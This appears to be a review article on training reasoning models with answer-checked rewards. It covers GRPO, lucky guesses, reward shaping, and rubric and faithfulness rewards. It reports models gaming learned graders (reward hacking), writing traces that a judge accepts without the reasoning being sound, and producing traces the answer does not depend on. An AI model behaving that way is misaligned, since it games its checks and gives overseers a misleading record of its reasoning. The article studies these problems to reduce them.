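# Rewarding Correct Answers, Located Evidence and Faithful Reasoning: Whether Combined Rewards Stop Lucky Guessing

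## How training on correct answers rewards lucky guesses

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they give an answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In the most common setup, the score depends on whether the final answer is correct. A model that guesses the right answer, or reaches it despite a mistake, therefore scores as well as one that works it out correctly. To address this, some developers add rewards for pointing to the right evidence, and for reasoning that fits the evidence, the answer or the computation that produced the answer. Researchers disagree about whether these additional rewards make models guess less or only make their explanations look better.

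### From a checked answer to a training step

Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as training on tasks whose outcomes a program can check, which removes the need to train a separate model to recognise good answers. Given a question with a known answer, the model samples a group of complete attempts, called rollouts. Each rollout consists of a reasoning trace (the text before the final answer) and the final answer, which the program compares with the known answer.

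*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gave the best-known demonstration. For mathematics, the model had to put its result in a fixed place, such as a box, where a simple rule could verify it. For programming, software ran the code against prepared test cases. Rollouts also earned an equally weighted format reward for putting their reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek-AI placed no constraint on the reasoning itself, and its R1-Zero model still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is correct, or on correctness and format, is called an answer-only reward.

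The scores then have to become a training step. DeepSeek-AI used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. The older standard method trained a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same question. A rollout with reward r gets the advantage

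A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and the standard deviation come from the rewards in its group. A positive advantage raises the probability of the rollout's text, a negative one lowers it, and the size of the advantage sets how hard the step pushes. With an answer-only reward, every token of a rollout (a token is a word or piece of a word) gets the same advantage. The decisive step and the irrelevant aside go up or down together.

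### Eight attempts at one question

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the average speed of a train that covers 150 kilometres in two and a half hours, and the options are 50, 60, 70 and 75 kilometres per hour. The model produces eight rollouts, and two of them answer 60. One trace gets there by dividing 150 by 2.5. The other relies on the claim that regional trains usually travel at about 60. The second rollout has a lucky right answer, which is a correct answer whose trace does not validly support it.

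If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the group's mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and its standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (This standard deviation divides by the group size, eight. Software that divides by seven instead gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The division and the remark about regional trains get exactly the same push because the calculation uses only each rollout's answer.

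Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) give the general formula in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. If n⁺ rollouts are right and n⁻ are wrong, each right one gets an advantage of √(n⁻/n⁺) and each wrong one gets −√(n⁺/n⁻), whatever the traces contain. Correct rollouts therefore get a larger advantage when they are rarer. A single correct rollout among sixteen gets √15 ≈ 3.87, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. This is useful on a hard problem with an open answer, because a rare success probably reflects good reasoning. On a four-option question, blind guessing alone would yield about four successes in sixteen, so a single success is weak evidence of good reasoning.

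They also calculate the model's chance of being right. If it derives the answer with probability p and otherwise guesses among k options, that chance is p + (1 − p)/k. Suppose k is 4 and the model can derive the answer to the train question one time in eight. Eight rollouts then contain, on average, one derived success and 1.75 lucky ones, so most of the correct answers it learns from are guesses.

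Whether training favours guessing depends on what produced the six wrong answers in the example. If they were all guesses, the seven guesses in the group average (1.73 − 6 × 0.58)/7 ≈ −0.25 while the one derivation gets +1.73, so the update favours derivation. If the six were failed derivations, the seven derivations average −0.25 and the one guess gets +1.73, so the update favours guessing. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so an answer-only reward favours guessing on questions where the model's derivations succeed less often than that.

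The chance of a lucky guess depends on the type of answer. Wang and colleagues sorted 7,399 problems from a mathematics training set by the form of their answers and classed 56% as "bounded", meaning that the answer comes from a finite list. These lists are often long, which makes a correct guess unlikely. A random guess hits a whole number between −10 and 10 with probability 4.76%, one between −100 and 100 with probability 0.5%, and an algebraic expression practically never. Weighted by how common each type is, the average over the whole set is about 1.5%. Answering "2" every time does slightly better, at 2.69%. Lucky guesses are far more likely on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

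Studies of reasoning traces report mixed results. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that correct answers very rarely come from invalid reasoning in open-answer mathematics. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes a model that reached 91.31% accuracy on logic problems after answer-only training, although its reasoning was still often unsound.

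Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, SignBalance, which gives every correct rollout the same fixed advantage however rare success was in its group. A model of 0.5 billion parameters trained this way averaged 36.61% accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks, against 34.24% with GRPO, and the gains were clearest on benchmarks with a small set of possible answers. So the large advantage GRPO gives a lone lucky guess does seem to do harm, at least in a very small model. But SignBalance still rewards derived and guessed answers equally, because it changes the weight of the checker's verdict without adding any information about the reasoning.

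Rewarding only the final answer hides other differences between rollouts too. When all eight answers are correct, the rewards are identical and every advantage is zero, even if half of the answers were guesses. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, found that the share of rollouts with zero advantage, from groups all right or all wrong, rose from about 40% to 69% while they trained a 7-billion-parameter model. A derivation that is sound until a slip in its last line also gets the same −0.58 as nonsense. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) calls such attempts near-misses. In its tests, near-misses scored close to thoroughly bad attempts, and lucky guesses scored about as well as good solutions. This held for the outcome reward and for two process reward models, which are trained to score the individual steps of a trace. Having a model grade the steps may therefore not be enough. *AudioRSI*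 (2026) raises the same problem for models that answer questions about sound recordings, where careful acoustic analysis gets the same reward as a lucky guess.

### Adding terms for evidence and reasoning

The obvious response is to score more than the answer. Combined rewards draw on three kinds of term. A correctness term is the answer check. A localisation term rewards the model for pointing to the right evidence, such as a region of an image, an interval in a video, a table cell or a place in a program. A faithfulness term rewards a trace for fitting something else: the source material, the stated answer or the computation that produced the answer. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

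R = w_a R_answer + w_l R_location + w_f R_faithfulness.

In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a sum of this form, plus a format term, to train models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Their scoring rules are concrete enough to apply by hand to an invented example. A model receives six passages and must name the town where the architect of the Halden Bridge was born. Passage 2 identifies the architect as Ida Moen, and passage 5 gives her birthplace, Bergen. Passage 4 is about the contractor, Karl Lund, who also came from Bergen.

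Suppose a trace contains a plan to find the architect and then her birthplace, and lists passages 2 and 4 as evidence. It cites passage 2 for the claim that Moen designed the bridge and passage 4 for the claim that she was born in Bergen. Its answer is "Bergen".

- **Answer:** the text matches the key, so it scores 1.
- **Location:** the rule gives 1 for listing exactly the supporting passages, 0.5 for a list that contains at least one of them but is not exact, and 0 for a list with none. Passages 2 and 4 earn 0.5.
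- **Faithfulness:** a judge model, meaning a model that scores another model's output, makes four yes-or-no checks and averages them. The reasoning follows the plan, it cites only the passages on its list, and the answer follows from it. But passage 4 does not support the claim about Moen. Three out of four gives 0.75.

With every weight set to 1 (a choice made here for simplicity), the trace that confused two people gets a total of 2.25, while a trace that used passages 2 and 5 properly would get 3. The answer-only reward gives both traces 1. The combined reward separates them as intended, though the flawed trace still gets three quarters of the full score.

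Terms with similar names can check very different things. Kancheti and colleagues, who train models to answer questions about photographs, score location by comparing the boxes that the model draws with reference boxes. The score rises with the overlap, falls if the centres or proportions differ, and is divided by the larger of the two box counts, so the model gains nothing by scattering extra boxes. *RSAT* (2026), which trains small models to answer questions about tables, has a "citation validity" term that checks only whether the cited cells exist, so citing any cell in the table earns full marks. Another term assesses relevance by using a small language model to estimate how probable it is that the cited values support each step. A third term discourages citing many cells at once, with a score that falls once a step cites more than three and reaches zero at eight.

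### Three meanings of faithfulness

*Evidence faithfulness*, also called grounding, is the extent to which the source material supports the statements in the trace. Kancheti and colleagues measure it with a judge model that sees the photograph and marks each sentence containing a visual claim as correct or incorrect. The score is the share of these sentences marked correct.

*Answer consistency* measures whether the trace leads to the answer the model gives. In one of their examples, the trace argues for "lamp" but the final answer is "box", which happens to be right. The judge reads only the trace and the answer, not the photograph, so a trace that misdescribes the photograph still counts as consistent if the answer follows from its errors.

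*Causal faithfulness* means that the answer depends on the written trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as information passing from the prompt into the trace and from the trace into the answer. If a misleading hint in the prompt changes the answer and the trace never reveals the hint's influence, some information reached the answer without passing through the trace. The paper requires the trace to be sufficient to determine the answer and to contain everything in the prompt that bears on the answer. Changing the trace must also change the answer.

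Reading a trace cannot settle this last point, so researchers intervene on the trace or the question. The usual tests, listed in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), are to ask for the answer without any reasoning, insert mistakes into the reasoning, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same in all these tests, the model probably did not need the trace. *Position* (2026) describes another approach, in which researchers change the feature of the question that the trace presents as decisive and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the trace implies it should.

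A response can easily have some of the three properties without the others. For example, suppose a photograph shows a box beside a door and a lamp under a distant window. A model is asked which object is nearest the door, and in every case below it correctly answers "box".

| What the trace contains, and what happens under intervention | Do its claims fit the photograph? | Does it lead to "box"? | Does the answer depend on it? |
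|---|---|---|---|
| "The lamp is under the window and the box is beside the door, so the box." Without the trace, the model still answers "box". | Yes | Yes | No |
| "There is a lamp under the window. My answer is the lamp." Without the trace, the model still answers "box". | Yes | No | No |
| "The box is hanging from the door handle, so the box." With "lamp" written in place of "box", the answer becomes "lamp". | No | Yes | Yes |
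| "I can't make out the picture, so I'll pick the box." With "lamp" written in place of "box", the answer becomes "lamp". | It makes none | Yes | Yes |

The open guess in the last row suggests that faithfulness rewards may not end guessing. It is about as honest as a trace can be, and it passes every test that applies to it. Requiring evidence does catch it. *RSAT*, for instance, gives a faithfulness score of zero to a reasoning step that cites no cells.

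The trace in the first row looks perfect. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studies this case in small synthetic problems with one intermediate step. Even when a model writes the correct step and the correct solution, an observer cannot tell whether it reasoned step by step or added the explanation afterward. To find out, the observer has to insert an intermediate step that does not fit the question and check whether the solution follows that step or the question. Correct answers are also a weak guide to whether the reasoning is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which measures unfaithfulness by how far a prediction depends on steps that should have no bearing on it, found no consistently clear association between unfaithfulness and correctness across the datasets and models it examined.

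### Reward shaping in its original sense

Engineers were adding extra rewards to guide learning long before language models, under the name of reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked when one can do this without changing which behaviour is best. They proved that it is safe to add, for each move from a state s to a state s′, the amount

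F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without further knowledge of the task, any other kind of addition may make an inferior behaviour optimal.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* show what goes wrong when added rewards aren't based on a potential. In the example, a bicycle gets 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for every move. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can keep gaining points by going back and forth forever instead of finishing. Something similar happened in a real experiment in 1998, when a simulated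 cyclist rode in circles around its starting point. Using a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal prevents this, because moving back loses the 3 points added for moving forward. Each round trip then loses 2 points, just as it did with no added reward.

Adding the potential-based term changes the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the whole ordering of behaviours by total reward is also unchanged.

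*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) shows how language models fit this framework. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an answer-only reward arrives at the last token. If a potential-based term with γ = 1 is added and summed over a rollout, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the potential of the finished text minus that of the question. The theory sets the final potential to zero, so all eight rollouts for a question receive the same extra amount, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. A true shaping term would therefore have no effect in a set-up with one total reward per rollout.

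Localisation and faithfulness terms are generally not of this form, although Kancheti and colleagues call adding them to the reward "additive shaping". They give different totals to finished rollouts with the same answer, such as the 3 and the 2.25 in the bridge question. Developers want this difference because they aim to reward sound derivations more highly where an answer-only reward leaves a tie. But the guarantee of the 1999 theorem then no longer applies, and a correct answer may not score highest. For example, a rollout on the bridge question might list passages 2 and 5 and pass all four of the judge's checks, but give the county instead of the town. With equal weights it scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A rollout that correctly answers "Bergen", but lists neither supporting passage and passes only one check, scores 1 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the training step favours the wrong answer.

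## The case for rewarding correct answers alone

In the train example, the guess and the division earned the same advantage. Defenders of answer-only rewards accept this, but they point out that training covers thousands of questions. A model that divides distance by time will also get the next speed question right, while one that relies on the usual speed of regional trains will mostly get it wrong. Valid reasoning should therefore earn more reward over time and become more common, without anyone having to define or grade it. Checking a number against an answer key also takes almost no compute and is hard to game, whereas reasoning is usually graded by another language model, whose weaknesses the model being trained can learn to exploit.

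### Why valid reasoning earns more on average

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned the first argument into a theorem. They count a trace as valid if it sets out the necessary and accurate logic leading to the right answer. For a given question, let p be the chance that the model writes a valid trace, α the chance that a valid trace ends in the right answer, and β the chance that an invalid one does. Their main assumption, the Logic Prior, is that α > β, because they believe models pick up enough knowledge and logic before reinforcement learning starts. They also assume a large group of rollouts that includes both right and wrong answers.

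The proof is short. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. A valid trace earns α on average and an invalid one β. Subtracting μ and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, gives the average advantages:

valid trace: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

invalid trace: −p(α − β)/σ

Since α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that each update makes valid traces more likely, so p keeps rising. They also expect the lead of valid traces, α − β, to widen during training as the model unlearns false information and careless reasoning.

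The averages are right, but α > β is not enough to conclude that p must rise. The theorem's invalid traces include both failed derivations and lucky guesses, which training can push in opposite directions. When the six wrong answers to the train question were failed derivations, the update favoured guessing. If the model can learn to stop making slips, p will rise anyway. If it can't learn the arithmetic, it can only change how often it attempts a derivation, and attempts are rewarded less often than guesses. So the stricter requirement that matters in practice is that attempted derivations, including those that fail, reach the right answer more often than guesses do. The condition α > β is much easier to meet, because a valid trace is defined partly by leading to the right answer.

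### When the lead shrinks

Even where valid traces lead, the size of their lead depends heavily on the question. The table applies the formulas to a hypothetical model in which one in five traces is valid, and valid traces give the right answer 95% of the time. The other traces are guesses. For the open numerical answer, guesses succeed 1.5% of the time, the average that Wang and colleagues calculated for a mathematics training set.

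| Type of question | Success rate of invalid traces | Lead of valid traces (percentage points) | Average advantage of a valid trace | Share of right answers with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open numerical answer | 1.5% | 93.5 | +1.86 | 94% |
| Four options | 25% | 70 | +1.15 | 49% |
| Two options | 50% | 45 | +0.73 | 32% |
| Memorised answer, recalled nine times in ten | 90% | 5 | +0.14 | 21% |
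| Yes-or-no question, model always guesses "yes", answer is "yes" | 100% | −5 | −0.40 | 19% |
| Same model, answer is "no" | 0% | 95 | +1.94 | 100% |

With two answer options, valid reasoning still reaches the right answer clearly more often than invalid reasoning, although two thirds of the right answers are lucky. Memorisation nearly removes this difference. In a group of sixteen with three valid traces and thirteen invalid ones, all sixteen recall or derive the right answer about 22% of the time, so they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. In another 14% of groups, the valid traces do worse than the invalid ones. Valid traces still do better on average, but it takes many groups for the difference to show.

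The last two rows cover the case where one label is much more common. If the correct answer is "yes" for 90% of the questions in a dataset, a model that always says "yes" does slightly better than careful reasoning on those questions and much worse on the rest. Careful reasoning again leads by 5 points on average, entirely because of the questions whose correct answer is "no".

Developers can avoid much of this by balancing the labels, removing questions the model has already seen and asking for open-ended answers. Biases and factual errors are harder to remove. Wen and colleagues concede that these may appear in traces that happen to reach the correct answer, and training will then reinforce them. They suspect this is why DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced hard-to-read traces that mixed languages, but did not test the idea.

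### Counting only answers with valid traces

When Wen and colleagues began, the best-known evidence seemed to be against them. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compared models before and after training on Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them with enough attempts. This suggested that training only makes a model quicker to produce answers it could already reach. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati makes a similar point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. If the right answer is already among a model's fifteen most likely answers, he says, training can make it the most likely one.

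Wen and colleagues reply that Pass@K rewards guessing when K is large. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if the trace is valid too. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning trace.) If G attempts include C right answers, of which D have valid traces, then

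Pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K)/(G choose K),

and CoT-Pass@K has D in place of C. The eight attempts at the train question had two right answers and one valid trace. For K = 4, that gives a Pass@K of 0.79 and a CoT-Pass@K of 0.50.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model with 32 billion parameters, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained with answer-only rewards on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each trace three times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the base model again caught up on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 exam, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so memorized answers are unlikely to have helped.

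One of the untrained model's lucky answers shows the kind of faulty reasoning the judge was catching. The problem describes a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola and its diagonals crossing at the origin. The model called the rhombus a square and placed the crossing point away from the origin, but still got the correct answer, 480.

The advantage was smaller on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems with free-form answers. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces also showed no clear gain at large K in mathematics, even on CoT-Pass@K. Models of this kind did improve at competitive programming, where Pass@K is more trustworthy because it is hard to guess a program that runs correctly.

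All the CoT-Pass@K results depend on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked by hand many of the cases where it had rejected every trace behind a right answer, and agreed that the errors were real. This check is weaker evidence about the traces the judge accepted. Requiring all three verdicts to be favourable filters out random mistakes, but a single model can miss the same error all three times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may simply have learned to write traces in which this judge finds no error.

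Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They trained fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B to imitate traces from different stages of the reinforcement learning, then tested the copies on AIME. Copies trained on traces from later stages scored higher, and those trained on the final model's traces nearly matched its accuracy. The same trend held for traces the judge had marked as flawed. This is good evidence that the reasoning improved in some useful way, although it doesn't show that every step was valid.

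They also repeated the training, which took over two weeks on 32 processors. The share of right answers with valid traces rose from the start, and performance on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 steps. But after 400 steps, when the model got most of the training questions right nearly every time, the median share was only about 0.7, so on half of these questions roughly three in ten or more of the right answers still had a flawed trace. In an earlier version of the paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that on hard questions the share of right answers grew faster than the share of those answers with valid traces. An answer-only reward cannot fix the remaining flawed traces, because a group in which every answer is right produces no advantages.

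### Why DeepSeek did not score the steps

Early in developing its reasoning model, DeepSeek-AI tried process reward models, which grade each step of the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning them. First, it is difficult to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is difficult to tell whether a step is correct, because labels produced by models may be unreliable and people cannot label enough steps. Third, DeepSeek-AI held that a learned grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model raises its score without reasoning better. Retraining the grader to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

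The account includes no measurements of these failed attempts, and "inevitably" is a strong claim to base on one laboratory's experience. DeepSeek-AI cautions that the failures do not show the approach cannot work, and it found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers and for guiding a search. But it did run into reward hacking with a different kind of learned grader, which scored general responses according to human preferences. It therefore used those scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage.

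It found that rules were reliable, and so was a language model that compared a short answer with a known correct one. The danger seems to come less from using a model as a checker than from having it judge an answer without a correct one to compare it with.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives another reason not to reward individual steps, which is that doing so might prevent a model from learning to correct itself. R1-Zero began writing "wait" and going back over its work, although nobody rewarded it for doing so. A strict grader would mark down the mistaken step before such a correction, even when the correction leads to a correct answer.

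DeepSeek has since added to its rewards but kept the principle. R1's reward included a term for keeping the trace in one language, which made the trace more readable but slightly reduced performance. For reasoning and agent tasks, the V3.2 model of December 2025 combined a rule-based outcome reward with a length penalty and a language term, neither of which checks whether the reasoning is valid. For general tasks, where no rule can check the answer, DeepSeek used a model to grade responses against criteria written for each prompt.

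*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls rewards for checkable answers the standard way to produce strong reasoning, but says they are limited to fields such as mathematics and competitive programming. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also describes them as standard, but proposes an extra reward.

### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, answer-only training should reduce the share of right answers that are lucky. The effect should be clearest where guesses rarely succeed, as with open numerical answers and programs that must pass tests, weaker on questions with four options, and weaker still on those with two. There may be no effect where the model has memorised the answers or most answers share one label. Progress should also stall once nearly every answer is right.

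The share of correct answers that are lucky is a better test than the number of lucky answers, because a model that gets twice as many questions right can produce more lucky answers even while its reasoning improves.

The results from Wen and colleagues' training run fit these predictions, including the stall. Yu and colleagues provide a less favourable test. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle with a reward for correctness and format, then tested it on five unfamiliar sets of logic problems and games. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 36.0% to 44.2%. The share of attempts with both a right answer and a valid trace, according to the same judge that Wen and colleagues used, rose from 15.3% to 18.8%. The model became more accurate, but its right answers were no less likely to be lucky, since about 42.5% of them had valid traces both before and after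 training.

With 128 attempts per question, the results look more like those of Wen and colleagues. The untrained Gemma model scored higher on Pass@K (89.5% to 87.6%), while the trained one scored higher on CoT-Pass@K (52.0% to 50.5%). However, the trained model's lead is small, unlike the persistent gap on AIME.

This refutation is incomplete. The theorem covers only the questions used in training, and model size may also matter. DeepSeek-AI's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gains on AIME, because the models wrote longer traces and began to repeat themselves. It succeeded with models of 32 billion parameters and more, and advised other researchers to use large models. The assumption that honest attempts beat guesses is most likely to fail in small models, which most of the controlled experiments on combined rewards use.

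The theorem also does not cover other properties of a trace. Answer-only training has made answers depend less on the trace in some tasks, and in some runs it has made traces contradict their answers more often. Neither result conflicts with the claim that valid reasoning earns more reward on average.

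## The case for scoring the reasoning as well

Wen and colleagues' theorem is about averages over many attempts. People who want to score the reasoning as well start from a single training step, where a reward that ignores the reasoning gives a correct answer the same score whether the model derived, guessed or recalled it.

Suppose the reward also scores the trace, so that each of the eight rollouts for the train question can earn 1 for the right answer and another 1 for a valid trace. The six wrong answers were guesses and earn nothing. The rollout that used division earns 2, and the one that made the remark about regional trains earns 1. Their advantages are +2.33 and +0.90, whereas the answer-only reward gave each of them +1.73. The lucky guess is still reinforced, but less strongly.

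The difference is larger, and the argument for scoring the reasoning is strongest, when all eight answers are right but four are guesses. The model learns nothing from an answer-only reward in this case. With the trace score, the four derivations get +1 and the four guesses get −1. The argument assumes a grader that can tell a valid trace from an invalid one, and most of the research effort has gone into building that grader.

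### An early comparison using human graders

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two approaches on primary-school word problems. They trained one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate human-written solutions. They trained another using only final answers, by repeatedly sampling many solutions from it and training it on those with the right answer. The two copies were about equally accurate, with the first getting 22.3% of problems wrong and the second 23.5%.

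Annotators then checked 200 correctly answered problems per model against a reference solution and marked the first serious mistake, if any, in each trace. They found mistakes in 11.4% of the imitating model's right answers and 19.8% of the answer-trained model's. In one problem that the answer-trained model got right, Tyrion changes his face mask twice per outing and goes out three times a day. The trace includes the claim that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reaches the correct total of 12 masks in two days. The percentages are rough. They fall to 4.8% and 7.9% if a mistake counts only when both annotators saw it, and rise to 18.0% and 31.7% if one annotator is enough.

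Uesato and colleagues also trained a grader to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right, without giving it labels for the steps. Its predictions still matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. When they selected training solutions with this grader instead of the answer key, trace errors among right answers fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. (In both cases the grader also helped to choose the final solution from 96 samples.) So training on answer labels alone can sometimes produce a grader of reasoning. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer, and they warn that the result may not carry over to subjects where bad reasoning often leads to good answers.

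### Six kinds of flawed solution

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) carried out the fullest study of lucky right answers in mathematics, *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, with a reward for correct answers only, and collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from four benchmarks. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed solutions reached right answers. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training then checked the solutions and revised the list into six types.

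| Type of flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero, when x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring the rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Several confused steps, then the correct "x = 1003" from nowhere | 21 |
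| Unverified assumption | Assuming a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that maximises the area | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 where x is 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These flaws differ greatly in seriousness. Forgetting to rule out x = 0, the most common type, is a gap in an otherwise reasonable derivation. A miracle step is much closer to a guess in the usual sense.

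One solution contains three of the flaws. The problem is to find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies a complicated equation for all positive integers n. The model tries two simple pairs, and both fail. It then writes down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checks the pair only for n = 1, presents it as a solution, and makes a calculation error while arguing that no other solution exists.

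To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and took its 64 most likely answers. This list included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It included the correct answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with the other flaws. The model evidently had some access to the answer before deriving anything.

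Mang and colleagues considered four explanations. The problems could be easy enough to solve without writing anything down, but on the harder sets the model got fewer than 20% right in one attempt even with reasoning. The answers could be easy to guess, but a blind guess is rarely right on AIME problems, and many of the other answers are formulas. The model could also be making rough estimates from cues in the question, or it could have memorised the answers before training began. They think memorisation probably explains much of the result, but acknowledge that their evidence for this is only a correlation.

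There are further reasons for caution. Sixty-four attempts give the model many chances to find the answer. For a problem whose answer is 809, the list also included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like estimation than memory. And if the 83% comes from the 21 miracle steps in the table, the gap between 83% and 63% is only about four cases. But whether the model remembers or estimates the answer matters little for the argument about rewards, because an answer-only reward rewards both.

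### From a marking scheme to a reward

Mang and colleagues' remedy is a separate marking scheme, or rubric, for every training problem. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the rubrics, each worth ten points. Its instructions included a sample rubric for a proof that four given points form a square: one point for stating what the proof has to establish, six for calculating the relevant lengths and angles, and three for connecting the results to the conclusion. Each rubric had to accept any valid method, list things a marker could observe, such as writing down the distance formula, and avoid vague words like "rigor". Several requirements targeted particular flaws. For example, solutions with a miracle step lose marks because the rubric requires an explicit link between steps.

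Mang and colleagues discarded problems where Gemini's answer disagreed with the answer key. Gemini then marked a range of sample solutions against the rubrics, and the researchers trained another copy of the 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce its marks. The resulting grader reads the problem, the rubric and a solution, then writes a short analysis and gives a whole-number mark from 0 to 10, which is divided by ten to produce the reward.

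They tested the grader by counting any mark below 10 as flagging the solution as flawed. Its F1 score was 0.693. (F1 combines the share of flagged solutions that are flawed with the share of flawed solutions that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.) An existing process reward model scored 0.381, and a model given the list of six flaws to look for scored 0.549. Among right answers with a mark of 0, 98.2% were lucky. That rate fell as the mark rose, but it was still 17.6% at a mark of 10.

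### What changed after rubric training

The comparison used two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and about 9,000 problems. One copy received the usual answer-only reward and the other received the rubric score instead, so the main results do not test a combined reward. A mixture of three parts rubric to one part answer appears only in a plot of response length.

On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 rose from 26.7% with the answer reward to 62.6% with the rubric. This measure works like CoT-Pass@K, with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge. Ordinary Pass@1024 also rose, from about 58% to about 84%, so rewarding the reasoning did not make the model worse at finding correct answers.

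The mix of flaws changed as well. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, neglected preconditions from 232 to 113 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to the longer derivations, which leave more room for small slips.

One of their examples makes this plausible. A point goes through the same three-step round of reflections and shifts six times, and the question asks where it started. The answer-trained model treated each step as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. It got the right answer by luck, because the point returns to its old position every two rounds. The rubric-trained model also made an error, an arithmetic slip while double-checking its answer, but it had found the two-round cycle and used it correctly, so it was not lucky in any important sense.

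The main weakness of these results is that Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the rubrics, marked the examples that trained the grader, and judged the final solutions. A model trained to satisfy Gemini's marking schemes might learn only to write in a way that Gemini accepts. To check, Mang and colleagues had people label 859 solutions with correct answers from the two models. Gemini rejected 295 of the 304 that people considered flawed, but also 93 of the 555 that people considered sound. It wrongly rejected 16% of the sound solutions from the answer-trained model and 17% from the rubric-trained one, so it was too strict but did not obviously favour either model.

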